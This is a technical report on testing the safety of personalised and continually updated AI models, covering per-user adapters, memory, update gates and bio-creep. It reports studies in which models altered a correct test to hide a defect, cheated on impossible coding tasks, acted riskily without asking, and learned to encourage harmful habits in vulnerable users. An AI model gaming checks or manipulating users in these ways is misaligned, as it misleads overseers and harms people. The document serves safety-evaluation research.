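Rerunning the safety tests after an update is practical when everyone shares one model. If a service gives each of a million users a separate adapter or memory, it has up to a million versions to test, and many will have changed again before the results arrive.

### What makes one user's version different

| Source of the difference | How long it lasts | What a tester has to copy |
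|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Until the next training round | The adapter and the exact base model |
| Stored memory | Until someone edits or deletes it | The notes and the software that chooses which ones to load |
| Test-time training with a reset | One answer | The input, the learning step and its settings |
| Test-time training without a reset | Until the operator restores old weights | The weights as they stood before the input |

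Repeating a user's training is a poor substitute for copying the adapter. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to predict how individual people would tag films. When they ran the same training twice on the same data, the two adapters' accuracy differed by two to three percentage points on average. Memory is easier to copy because it is mostly text, but a model tested with all of a user's notes loaded at once may behave differently from a product that picks three of them for each request.

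### Sampling users' versions

The simplest plan is to copy a random sample of versions and test those. Suppose a developer tests 300 out of a million and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of all versions could still be faulty, which would affect about 10,000 users.

That figure assumes that each test finds any fault that is there. If a share P of versions is faulty, and a test finds the fault in a faulty version with probability q, the chance of 300 clean results is

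(1 − Pq)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when Pq is about 1%. If the tests find only half of the faults, q is 0.5 and P could be about 2%, or 20,000 of a million users.

The value of q depends on how many requests each version gets. A fault that affects one request in 100 has a 63% chance of appearing in 100 requests and a 95% chance of appearing in 300. Testing 300 versions with 300 requests each takes 90,000 requests. Lowering the limit from 10,000 users to 100 would take 30,000 clean versions and nine million requests, almost a full day's traffic for the example service in earlier sections.

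The developer could instead spread the 90,000 requests over 90,000 versions, one each. If 1% of versions have the fault, this should produce about nine failures, and the chance of seeing none is about one in 8,000. With 300 requests to each of 300 versions, the chance of missing the fault is about 6%. Testing more versions with fewer requests each is therefore better at detecting that something is wrong. But nine failures in 90,000 could equally mean that every version fails once in 10,000 requests. To find out which, the developer has to test the versions that failed repeatedly.

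An overall average has the same weakness. Suppose 99% of versions fail on 0.1% of requests and the other 1% fail on 5%. The average failure rate is 0.149%, which would pass a gate that tolerated an increase of 0.1 percentage points, even though 10,000 people have a model that fails 50 times as often as everyone else's. A gate for personalised models therefore also needs to limit the share of versions whose own failure rate is too high.

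Personalisation seems to serve some groups of users worse than others. *PAFO* (2026) reports that personalised reward models, which predict what answers a user will like, are less accurate for people whose preferences few others share. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that personalised answers leave out useful options, and that the omitted options differ between groups.

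Stratified sampling helps if the developer can guess where the faults are. Suppose the developer tests 300 of the 10,000 versions that have changed most, and 300 of the other 990,000. If none of the 600 is faulty, at most about 100 users in the first group have a faulty version, but the limit for the second group is still about 9,900. The extra tests are worthwhile if large changes cause most of the faults, and that depends on how the developer measures change. KL divergence on the relevant requests would be a better measure than distance between weights, which earlier experiments showed to be a poor guide.

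Sorting versions by kind of use may work even better for memory. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) added harmless conversations on one theme, such as depression or money trouble, to simulated users' histories. Harmful answers increased mainly on requests related to that theme. A developer could therefore run extra self-harm tests on versions whose memories mention depression, though sorting users that way means reading very sensitive notes.

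### Testing the procedure on simulated users

A developer can also test the update procedure by inventing users, letting the real software learn from them, and running safety tests on the resulting versions. The developer can do this before release and without private data.

In *The Memory Trap*, the most detailed recent example, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave current models harmless tasks and let them write notes with a memory tool. The researchers then loaded the notes into a new session with a different kind of task, where the right behaviour did not depend on memory.

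| How the notes arose | Behaviour tested later | Model | No memory | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asked for fewer confirmations during coding chores | Risky everyday action taken without asking | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 79% |
| Same | Same | Claude Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 58% |
| User complained of feedback that had missed errors | Sound argument called flawed | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
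| Model correctly updated outdated software tests | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| Same | Same | Claude Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

The tester has to run the model with the notes loaded, because inspecting the notes is not enough. A filter for malicious notes would have found nothing in these experiments, since no one was trying to cause harm. Checking for notes that are too broad would not be enough either. In a rating exercise, 93% of 599 notes were judged broader than the user's instruction, but the ratings did not consistently predict which notes led to unsafe actions.

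The tester also has to use the product's own memory format. In another experiment, a correct software test was failing because the program had a real defect. With its own notes from earlier sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test in 82% of attempts so that it no longer detected the defect, but with a transcript of the same sessions it did so in under 1%. The Fable 5 result is also a reason not to carry a finding over from one base model to another, in either direction.

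Liang and colleagues designed the risky scenarios to expose this problem, so 79% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. They recommend tests with real users and long histories, which they did not have.

Guo and colleagues had found a similar effect on older models with a broader set of harmful requests. They built memories from the everyday conversations of ten simulated people and tried five memory systems on each of five models. Every combination gave harmful answers more often than the same model without memory. Depending on the memory system, GPT-4o's rate rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 9.0% to between 21.4% and 30.9%. A developer that changes the memory system should therefore repeat the safety tests even if the model stays the same.

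The mixture of requests matters in test-time training. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a model answers each question many times and is rewarded for answers that agree with the majority. The changes carry over from one question to the next. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, measuring the rate of harmful answers on three sets of prompts. After training on maths questions alone, the rate changed by six points or less in 14 of the 15 comparisons and fell by 30 points in the other. But when they mixed 50 ordinary instructions into the maths, harmful answers increased in all three models they tested. They attribute the increase to the training rewarding following instructions in general. A test that simulated a user asking only about maths would have missed this increase.

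Resetting the weights after each answer limits how long damage lasts, but training can still damage the model during that answer. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that training only on the user's own prompt can weaken refusals in smaller models.

Simulated users should include people who are rare in the real population. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, now an old model, on ratings from simulated users of a therapy chatbot. Most gave sensible ratings, but as few as 2% were easily influenced and rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise those users from their background details and encourage their harmful habits, while still giving the others appropriate advice. Standard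 tests often showed no substantial increase in sycophancy or toxicity. All the users shared the same weights, so even testing every set of weights would have missed the fault unless the test conversations included vulnerable people. A random group of 100 simulated users has a 13% chance of containing nobody from a 2% minority, so it is better to create such users on purpose.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a single hostile user can use only prompts and ratings to change a shared model's behaviour for everyone. A separate adapter for each user would confine that damage to one account, as long as the developer doesn't merge what the adapters learn into the shared model.

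### Testing the base and limiting every adapter

The developer could test the base model thoroughly and then restrict each adapter enough that the results still apply to the personalized versions. Testing the base alone is not enough, because personalization can weaken safety and reasoning. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of learning individual preferences and found declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests. The study used mostly reward models and only five to eight users per dataset, so its results are a reason for concern but don't show how large the decline would be for assistants in general.

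*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) presents LINEUP, a method that keeps a shared bank of adapter parts and trains only eight numbers for each user, compared with 4.19 million in the private adapters tested. LINEUP still beat eight other methods on all six tasks, which included tagging films and predicting ratings. These tasks measure how well a model matches a user's preferences, so they provide no evidence about refusals.

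Eight numbers are few enough to test fairly systematically. If each has a fixed upper and lower limit, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations of these limits, and a developer could run a full suite on all of them. This wouldn't prove that the values in between are safe. LINEUP also selects among the shared parts according to the user's history and the current request, so two people with the same eight numbers can still get different models.

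Ordinary adapters also have a lot in common. Sui and colleagues found that 32 directions, 0.8% of those available, captured 54–68% of the squared size of other users' adapter changes. Random directions captured under 1%. Testers could therefore learn much by moving the base model along these directions and repeating the safety tests, but the other 32–46% of the squared size lies outside them.

A certified region would cover every adapter inside it, no matter how many there were, but the certificates described earlier apply to classifiers and small game-playing agents. A limit on weights also does not constrain memory.

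### Testing each version before it goes live

The remaining option is to make every device or account test its own version, and to keep the base model for any user whose version fails. Google tried the measurement part of this on phone keyboards in 2019. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, used a next-word predictor with 1.4 million weights, tiny by current standards. Each phone went through these steps:

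1. Split the user's stored text by date, with the earliest 80% for training and the rest for testing.
2. Measure the shared model's accuracy on the test part.
3. Train a personal copy on the training part.
4. Measure the personal copy on the same test part.
5. Send the accuracy figures to Google, but not the text.

Wang and colleagues proposed a gate that would accept a personal model only if it improved the user's experience. In symbols, the phone would switch to it if

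accuracy(personal) − accuracy(shared) ≥ τ

The paper gives no value for τ and leaves live use of the accepted models to future work. In measurements from more than 300,000 phones, the best training settings raised average accuracy from 16.6% to 19.0%, and 47% of users gained at least two percentage points. One bad choice of settings lowered the average by 1.9 points. The average alone is a poor basis for choosing settings. In another comparison, the settings with the lower average gain (1.5 points against 1.8) gave more users a gain of at least two points (39% against 29%).

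A test on a single user's data is noisy. Suppose a phone has 1,000 held-out words, and the personal model gets 60 right that the shared model missed but misses 40 that the shared model got right. The personal model is two percentage points more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to four. If the phone accepts any gain above zero, about half of all useless updates will pass by luck. If it requires the whole interval to lie above zero, about 2.5% of useless updates will still pass, or 2,500 out of every 100,000, and many useful updates will fail. Wrong rejections matter less here than in most release decisions because the user keeps the tested shared model.

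The keyboard test measured only accuracy. A language model's gate would also need safety tests, which the developer could send to every phone. Generating 500 answers of 100 tokens each, at 20 tokens a second, would take about 42 minutes, which is feasible while the phone charges overnight. The phone would also need a small judge model to score the answers. Even if all 500 passed, the true failure rate could still be 0.6%.

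Memory could have a similar gate, in which the software tries a new note on a few unrelated tasks before saving it. For test-time training, the check has to finish within the time it takes to answer. Antonelli and colleagues propose a quick check that doesn't require the model to generate new text. The provider keeps a private set of harmful requests and answers, and measures whether the update has made those answers more likely. In their tests, the check caught every harmful update and flagged at most 2% of harmless ones, but they expect that an attacker who knew about it could probably evade it.

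*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes a system Apple built for a similar purpose. It first evaluated and tuned models on users' devices, and later also trained neural networks across them. But there is still no large-scale evidence on the safety of personalised language models. The keyboard study had hundreds of thousands of real users, but it measured word prediction. The recent memory experiments measured harmful behaviour, but with simulated users. The main film-tagging test had 19 people.

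### When the base model changes

A new base model can invalidate every adapter at once. Old adapters won't load if the new model has different layers. If the layers are the same, the adapters will load but may work badly, which is harder to notice. Chen and colleagues copied adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later version with the same structure. Average accuracy fell by 7.2 points, with declines for 18 of the 19 users, and 23% of previously correct answers became wrong.

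They also compared ways of replacing the adapters when the structure does change. Their own method, Heirloom, records the old personal model's predictions on the user's stored film descriptions and trains a new adapter to match them, so the phone doesn't have to keep the user's original tags. The table covers three upgrades, from Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini to their successors.

| Replacement | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers that became wrong |
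|---|---|---|
| General adapter with nothing personal | −15.4, −12.1, −13.7 | 47%, 38%, 38% |
| Retraining on the user's tags | +2.4, +2.3, +0.1 | 21%, 15%, 17% |
| Heirloom | +1.9, +0.6, −0.3 | 14%, 15%, 13% |

Even the best replacements changed at least one in eight previously correct answers, while average accuracy stayed about the same or improved. A per-user regression test should therefore keep a list of cases that used to pass, as a shared suite does. Heirloom tends to preserve the old model's mistakes, so it would probably carry over unsafe behavior too. One upgrade with Heirloom took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery, not including any safety testing.

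Retraining millions of adapters on servers would take a lot of compute. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ReLoRA* that retraining 2,000 adapters takes about 8,000 GPU-hours, and at that rate a million would take four million GPU-hours. Developers also can't easily tell which base updates are harmless. When Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B further on four subjects in turn, an old adapter did worse on all four later versions than on the original. Among those four, it did best on the last, which had the most training.

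Apple has dealt with the problem for app developers by no longer supporting adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems, according to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on its developer forum. In *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple had told developers to train a separate adapter for each version of its on-device model and to evaluate each one, including for safety. These adapters belonged to apps, not individual users, so there were far fewer of them than there would be per-user versions.

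### How much a tester may see

Sampling real versions requires access to private material. Memory notes may describe someone's health or debts. An adapter also retains information about its training data, even though it looks like a meaningless list of numbers. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders may be able to work out whether a particular record was used to train it.

Running the tests on the device avoids most of this, because the phone can send back only a score. But a developer who sees that 200 versions failed can't examine any of them, and has to reproduce the fault with simulated users, which is hard if the fault came from an unusual history.

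Users can report problems because they see what their own version does. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) favours audits of individual interactions, but warns that people in minorities may encounter more harm and have to do more of the work of explaining it. Users also won't report faults that they like or fail to notice.

The developer could ask volunteers to let it copy their adapter and notes. It could then investigate a fault properly, but people with the most sensitive histories are probably the least likely to agree. If 300 volunteers' versions all pass, the 1% limit applies only to people who would volunteer, and the developer has no comparable figure for everyone else.

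## How can a series of approved updates avoid slow decline?

A model can get steadily worse even when every update is correctly assessed, because most gates allow a small loss and small losses add up. How far the model can decline depends mainly on which earlier version each update has to match.

### Twenty small losses

Drug researchers use non-inferiority tests to check that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin, ε. The rule suggested earlier for short suites applies the same test to models. An update passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change in score lies above −ε.

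Suppose the margin is one point and each of 20 successive updates truly lowers the score by 0.5 points. Each update correctly passes because it is within the margin of its predecessor, but after all 20 the model is 10 points worse. On Composer's five-hour schedule, 20 updates would take just over four days.

More test data makes this worse, because such an update passes more often with a larger test. If consecutive versions disagree on 4% of test cases, it passes about 80% of the time with 12,500 cases. None of these approvals is an error, so lowering the test's error rate doesn't help.

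Comparing every update with the original model stops the decline. If each update loses 0.5 points and the limit is one point, the first update passes, the second is exactly at the limit, and the third, at 1.5 points below the original, should fail. But this also blocks some improvements. If a model has already lost 0.9 points on one test, an update that loses another 0.3 there is rejected, even if it gains five points elsewhere.

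A fixed reference also does not protect later gains. If the model has gained eight points since its release, a new version could lose almost nine and still pass. The developer can prevent this by comparing each update with the best version so far, but that comparison will block more updates.

### The bio-creep study

Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in medical software that keeps learning (*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, 2019). They borrowed the term bio-creep from drug research, where it means the gradual decline that occurs when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved.

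The simulated software decides whether patients have a condition. Its two scores are sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition that it detects, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition that it clears. The manufacturer may propose any change, including a harmful one.

Feng and colleagues define which changes are acceptable with a graph. Each model is a point, and an arrow runs from model f to model f′ if

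score_k(f′) ≥ score_k(f) − ε_k for every measure k, and score_k(f′) > score_k(f) for at least one

Even if each update is an acceptable replacement for the version before it, the last version may not be an acceptable replacement for the first. Suppose the margin is five points and version A has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Version B, with 76% and 81%, is an acceptable replacement for A, and version C, with 77% and 77%, is an acceptable replacement for B. But C is not an acceptable replacement for A, because it is worse on both measures.

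The study compares two simple policies. Baseline approves any version that proves acceptable relative to the original model, and Reset does the same relative to the current one. Both use a 5% significance level and don't correct for repeated testing.

Feng and colleagues also propose two error rates for a whole series of approvals. They call an approval bad if the new version is an unacceptable replacement for at least one previously approved version. One of the error rates, the bad approval count, is the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent time points.

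The other error rate, bad approval and benchmark ratios, suits a developer who will accept an occasional drop if the model improves overall. A benchmark is an approved version that has tested as superior to the previous benchmark. The first ratio is

expected number of bad approvals / expected value of (1 + number of new benchmarks)

and the second puts the number of bad benchmarks, those not truly superior, on top. Dividing by the number of approvals would be easier to manipulate, because a manufacturer could switch back and forth between two equivalent models to collect harmless approvals.

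The policies that control these rates, called BAC and BABR after them, combine three techniques:

- Gate-keeping: the software compares a candidate with each approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate has to get through a comparison that it should fail, so every comparison can use the full error level.
- Group-sequential testing: the software may check a candidate several times as data arrive, up to a maximum wait, and divides the candidate's error level between the checks.
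- Alpha-investing: each candidate's tests use up part of a total error budget. Under BAC, that part comes back once the tests have left the window. BABR can also earn budget by finding new benchmarks.

With an infinite window, BAC would never get budget back and would become almost unable to approve anything, a problem known as alpha-death. Feng and colleagues used a window of 15 time points and a budget of 0.2. Splitting that budget evenly gives each candidate an error level of just over 1%, compared with 5% under Reset.

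### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a five-point margin. In the first simulation, every proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current version on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which one worsened. This simulation ran for 200 time points, with at least 200 newly labelled patients at each. In the second, proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternately worsened and improved. In the third, each proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures. The table gives sensitivity, and the specificity figures are nearly the same.

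| Policy | Steady decline: final | Rise and fall: final | Rapid improvement: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Omitted | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, Reset lost 7.3 points over about nine updates, which was more than the margin. Baseline prevented this loss but did badly in the second simulation, where the original model was so weak that nearly every later version looked acceptable by comparison. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations.

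In the third simulation, BAC and BABR delayed improvements but didn't prevent them, since every policy that allowed updates ended near 80%. The paper's text mentions a 4% gap between the final BABR and Reset models, but its results table gives 80.2% for both.

Gating updates held back performance more when the manufacturer simply retrained one model on a growing set of patients. Average sensitivity over the run was 82.5% with BAC, 84.0% with Reset and 92.2% with no gate. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies control bio-creep without greatly slowing improvement. That conclusion is fair if the alternative is Reset, but much less fair if most updates are good enough to need no gate.

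The policies also depend on a stable population. In one simulation, each proposed version was worse than the current one on average but looked better at certain times. BAC approved some of these versions, and the final model's sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a model that never changed.

In the journal version, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) advise checking, before using either policy, that the ranking of past versions stays fairly stable. They also accept that no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. They suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

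### When the population changes

A count of bad approvals is not meaningful if the ranking of versions keeps changing, because a version that looks worse this month may be better next month. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) instead limits the average loss over the whole period.

This requires a safe alternative to making a prediction. The software may abstain, for example by referring the patient to a doctor, at a fixed cost δ. The method, called learning to approve, works in rounds:

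1. The manufacturer proposes a new version.
2. Several approval strategies, from never approving to approving at once, each divide their trust between abstaining and the versions proposed so far.
3. The software combines these choices, giving more weight to strategies that have done well, and then abstains or makes a prediction.
4. New labelled cases arrive, and the software calculates what each strategy would have lost.
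5. It multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where λ sets how quickly it learns, and rescales the weights to add up to one.

Suppose abstaining costs 0.15, one strategy loses 0.35 per round, and λ is 1.6. The strategy's weight relative to abstaining shrinks by a factor of exp(−1.6 × 0.2), or 0.73, in each round. After ten rounds it has about 4% of its original relative weight. Since always abstaining is one of the strategies, the software can try risky ones without letting them dominate for long. The guarantee is

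expected average loss over all rounds ≤ δ + ε

provided that the population changes by no more than a known amount between rounds. The limit was fairly loose in the simulations, where ε was 0.6δ, so the average loss could be 60% above the cost of abstaining.

With 12 strategies to choose from, the method matched or beat the best of four fixed strategies in all four simulated settings. No fixed strategy did well in all of them. Repeated testing against the abstention cost worked in stable populations but failed when the population shifted after each approval.

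Feng also tried the method on records from more than 40,000 intensive-care patients. The model predicted deaths in hospital, and a new version was proposed every quarter. A frozen model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. Approving every update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, and learning to approve came close at about 0.08. The gate is meant to block harmful updates, but there were none in this case.

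The new guarantee is weaker because it allows a very bad update as long as good rounds offset the harm. It also covers only one measure, so a gain in accuracy could hide a loss for a small group of patients.

### Later work: budgets and references

According to an FDA research project, a new test set for every update may be impractical when updates come in rapid succession. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that reuses one test set. The developer learns only whether each update passed, which limits overfitting to the test. When an update passes, its share of the error budget goes to later tests. In a simulation with 15 opportunities to update, reallocating the budget this way raised the average number of approvals from two to between 4.5 and 5.5, while the chance of approving any unacceptable update stayed within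 10%.

Recent studies apply similar ideas to AI agents that rewrite their own prompts or tools. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, set one error budget for all the changes an agent makes to itself. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a gate for an unlimited series of edits, where the kth test gets a share of the budget proportional to 1/(k log²(k + 1)), so the hundredth test gets only about 1/7,000 of the budget. The gate also allows for edits that may change the kind of tasks the agent later faces.

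Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, avoid such tiny shares by controlling the proportion of accepted updates that are bad. Their gate runs a non-inferiority test against the current version, and each acceptance adds to its budget. In experiments on question answering and programming, an average of 2.78% of accepted updates made the agent worse, compared with 45.59% for a gate that accepted any higher score.

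This is a large improvement, but the guarantee still allows bio-creep, because a loss smaller than the margin doesn't count as a bad update. In the example of 20 updates, the proportion of bad updates would be zero. The proportion also has the number of accepted updates as its denominator, which the bio-creep study deliberately avoided.

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, deal with the choice of reference directly. Their gate accepts a change if the average score rises by at least a set amount and no category of task falls more than η below a reference score. If every measured score is within e of its true value, then for every version that goes into service,

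true score in each category ≥ true reference score − η − 2e

where the reference is either the original version or the best score so far in that category. The limit stays the same however many updates follow. If the reference is the current version, each update can take another η from the same category while the average keeps rising. In simulations with this moving reference, the largest loss in a category reached 50 points.

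Hamm and Zhang also let a language model edit prompts for a set of reasoning tasks. When the gate checked only the average score, the score for a category dropped seriously at some stage in 13 of 30 runs, although no such drop was visible in the final prompt. When the gate used the original or the best scores as the reference, none of 30 runs had such a drop.

China's medical device regulator already uses a reference that stays fixed between registrations. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, retraining on new data counts as a major change if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. Small losses from successive updates therefore can't build up unnoticed before the next registration, unless the test is too small to detect the combined loss.

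### Would this work for a language model?

The mathematics doesn't depend on how an update arises, so it should apply to new weights as well as new prompts. The practical requirements are harder to meet for language models, because many of their answers have no agreed label. The medical simulations had between 200 and 650 correctly labelled patients at most time points. Refusals of clearly harmful requests are the easiest case, because an AI judge can score them in large numbers and most people agree that the model should refuse.

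A language model is also evaluated on far more than two measures. If a harmless update has to pass 50 independent non-inferiority tests and has a 90% chance of passing each, it passes all of them only 0.5% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires a pass rate of about 99.6% on each test, which takes roughly twice as many test cases, a large but manageable increase.

Disagreement about how to weigh the measures is a bigger problem. When researchers trained Mistral-7B with examples of refusals, it gave far fewer harmful answers but refused many more harmless requests. Neither version is an acceptable replacement for the other under the graph, so the gate would keep whichever came first. Somebody has to decide how many unnecessary refusals are acceptable to prevent one harmful answer, and users, regulators and the developer may disagree.

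The error budget also has to match the speed of updating. For a device that changes once a month, a window of 15 updates lasts more than a year. For Composer it lasts about three days, so a limit of 0.2 bad approvals per window would allow more than 20 a year. BAC would have to compare each candidate with every earlier approved version, which could mean running dozens of old models after a week. Comparing with the original and the best recorded scores takes much less computation, but recorded scores are comparable only if the test requests still come from the same population.

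Abstaining has no exact equivalent either. A service could fall back on the last thoroughly tested model, but that model's performance can also decline as the world changes, so the loss from using it is not fixed.

Fresh test data may be the tightest limit. Suppose a model with 20 categories changes every five hours for a year, and the developer wants every measured score to be within one point of its true value, with 95% confidence for the whole year. By Hamm and Zhang's formula, each update needs about 78,000 fresh test cases per category, or 1.6 million across all 20. The example service with 10 million requests a day receives only about two million in five hours.

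The developer could instead run this comparison once a week and treat the week's 34 updates as one. It would then need about 1.2 million cases out of 70 million weekly requests, but users could spend up to a week on versions that nobody had compared with the original.

Rare categories would still be short of data. If one request in 10,000 asks for malware, the service receives only about 7,000 such requests a week. The measured refusal rate could be wrong by about 2.9 points. With a tolerance of one point, the guarantee would allow the true rate to fall almost seven points below the original. To get a tighter limit, the developer would have to write new malware requests or collect them for longer.

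## Can any fixed set of tests certify an endless series of updates?

The gates in the previous section use up fresh test cases with every update. Passing a fixed suite once would require far fewer, but it can't by itself certify every later version, because a suite checks a model's behaviour only on the requests it contains. For any suite of 10,000 requests, a model could answer all of them correctly and still comply with every malware request outside the suite. To conclude anything about other requests or later versions, a developer needs an assumption about how the updates behave.

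### When one suite can cover every version

One assumption that works is that learning can reach only a limited number of models. Suppose the suite is a random sample of n requests from the traffic the model will serve, and every update produces one of M possible models. By Hoeffding's inequality, with a correction for testing M models at once, all M measured failure rates lie within ε of the true ones, with 95% confidence, if

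n ≥ ln(40M) / (2ε²)

This guarantee holds however many updates follow, even if they exploit the suite, because it covers every model the updates could reach. The table gives the number of test cases needed for estimates accurate to within one percentage point.

| What learning can change | Test cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18,400 |
| The choice between a million models | 87,500 |
| Eight 16-bit numbers | 462,000 |
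| 4.19 million 16-bit numbers | 232 billion |

The personalisation method LINEUP trains eight numbers for each user, while the private adapters in the same study have 4.19 million. The larger figure is a worst case, since training probably reaches only a small part of what an adapter could represent. But to use a smaller figure, the developer would have to know which part.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies the same problem for agents that modify themselves. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises the main theorem, learning guarantees that hold for any data survive self-modification if and only if the reachable models have a bounded VC dimension. For yes-or-no outputs, this is the largest number of inputs on which the reachable models can produce every possible pattern of answers. An agent can lose the guarantee through changes that look sensible,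 such as adding capacity because it raises its score. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that a finite amount of corrective feedback may then no longer generalise.

Developers can deliberately keep the set of models small. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* allows changes only to a small steering adapter and to the software around a frozen base model. Composer's training adjusts all of the model's weights, so the formula gives no usable guarantee for it. When all the weights can change, training can select models whose suite scores overstate how well they really behave. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that repeated use of a fixed suite can make later versions of an agent depend on that suite.

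### Safe updates that are unsafe together

Updates that are safe separately can be unsafe together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a banking assistant. One update adds Bob to the group of authorised users, and another adds a new account that authorised users can open. Each is acceptable alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

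Zhang and colleagues kept the language model fixed (Qwen3-32B) and updated the agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools with existing methods and no attacker. They ran each request with neither of two updates, with each update alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the first three runs were safe, each update alone kept the agent useful, and the run with both was unsafe.

| Benchmark | Pairs that were safe separately | Unsafe together |
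|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

The rates differ mostly because the benchmarks differ. The lowest rate comes from a much broader mix of tasks, and the highest is based on 11 pairs. In another 18 cases, three updates were unsafe together although every pair of them was safe.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With n versions of each of three components, there are 3n² + n³ combinations, which is 1,300 for ten versions and just over a million for 100. With 100 versions of each, one new prompt adds 10,200 more. A developer could instead test just the combination it is about to release, but this would reveal a bad interaction only if a test request activates all the parts involved. Zhang and colleagues therefore check combinations during use, just before the agent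 acts. This cut the failure rate to at most 1.27% while checking 20–34% of proposed actions.

The study changed only the software around a model, so it gives no failure rate for weight updates. But a service that separately updates a shared model, a user's adapter and the user's memory also creates untested combinations of the three.

### Limited risk and endless improvement

Testing every update avoids relying on an old pass. In Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, the question is whether a gate can do this for ever. Let δₙ be the false acceptance rate at update n, the share of unsafe updates that the gate lets through. Let TPRₙ be the true positive rate, the share of safe updates that it accepts. Scrivens wants both of these to hold:

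δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

If the first condition holds and no δₙ equals 1, the gate has some chance of never accepting an unsafe update. The second condition means that it never stops accepting safe ones. A gate that rejects every update meets the first condition but not the second.

The two conflict when safe and unsafe updates can get the same test results. A gate accepts some range of results. If it narrows the range to keep out more unsafe updates, it also loses safe ones. Scrivens expresses this as

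TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

where C and β depend on how much the results overlap, and β is less than 1. Suppose safe and unsafe updates both have bell-shaped scores, with averages one standard deviation apart (a separation of 1). Then β can be 2/3 and C about 2.7, so cutting the false acceptance rate a thousandfold lowers the ceiling on useful acceptances a hundredfold.

Adding up this bound over all updates gives the main theorem. If δₙ falls at least as fast as c/n^p for some p above 1, and the overlap meets a mild condition, the true positive rates have a finite sum. For example, with δₙ = 0.1/n², the false acceptance rates add up to about 0.16, and the true positive rates can't add up to more than about 2.1, however long the series.

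The theorem does not apply to error rates that fall more slowly but still have a finite total, such as 1/(n ln² n). At those rates, the best possible gate may meet both conditions. Scrivens considers the faster schedules the ones that matter in practice, but *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* already divides its error budget on almost exactly this slower schedule. The theorem is therefore not a general proof that testing must fail.

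Scrivens also gives a limit for a finite series, which has no such exception. For N updates and a total risk budget B, the most that a gate can accept is

N × TPR(B/N)

where TPR(δ) is the best true positive rate possible at false acceptance rate δ. With a million updates and a budget of 1, each update gets a false acceptance rate of one in a million. The table assumes a separation of 1 and compares the limit with a verifier, a gate that accepts only what it can prove safe, which here accepts half of the updates.

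| Updates | Most that a test-based gate can accept | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 500,000 |

### How much depends on the assumptions

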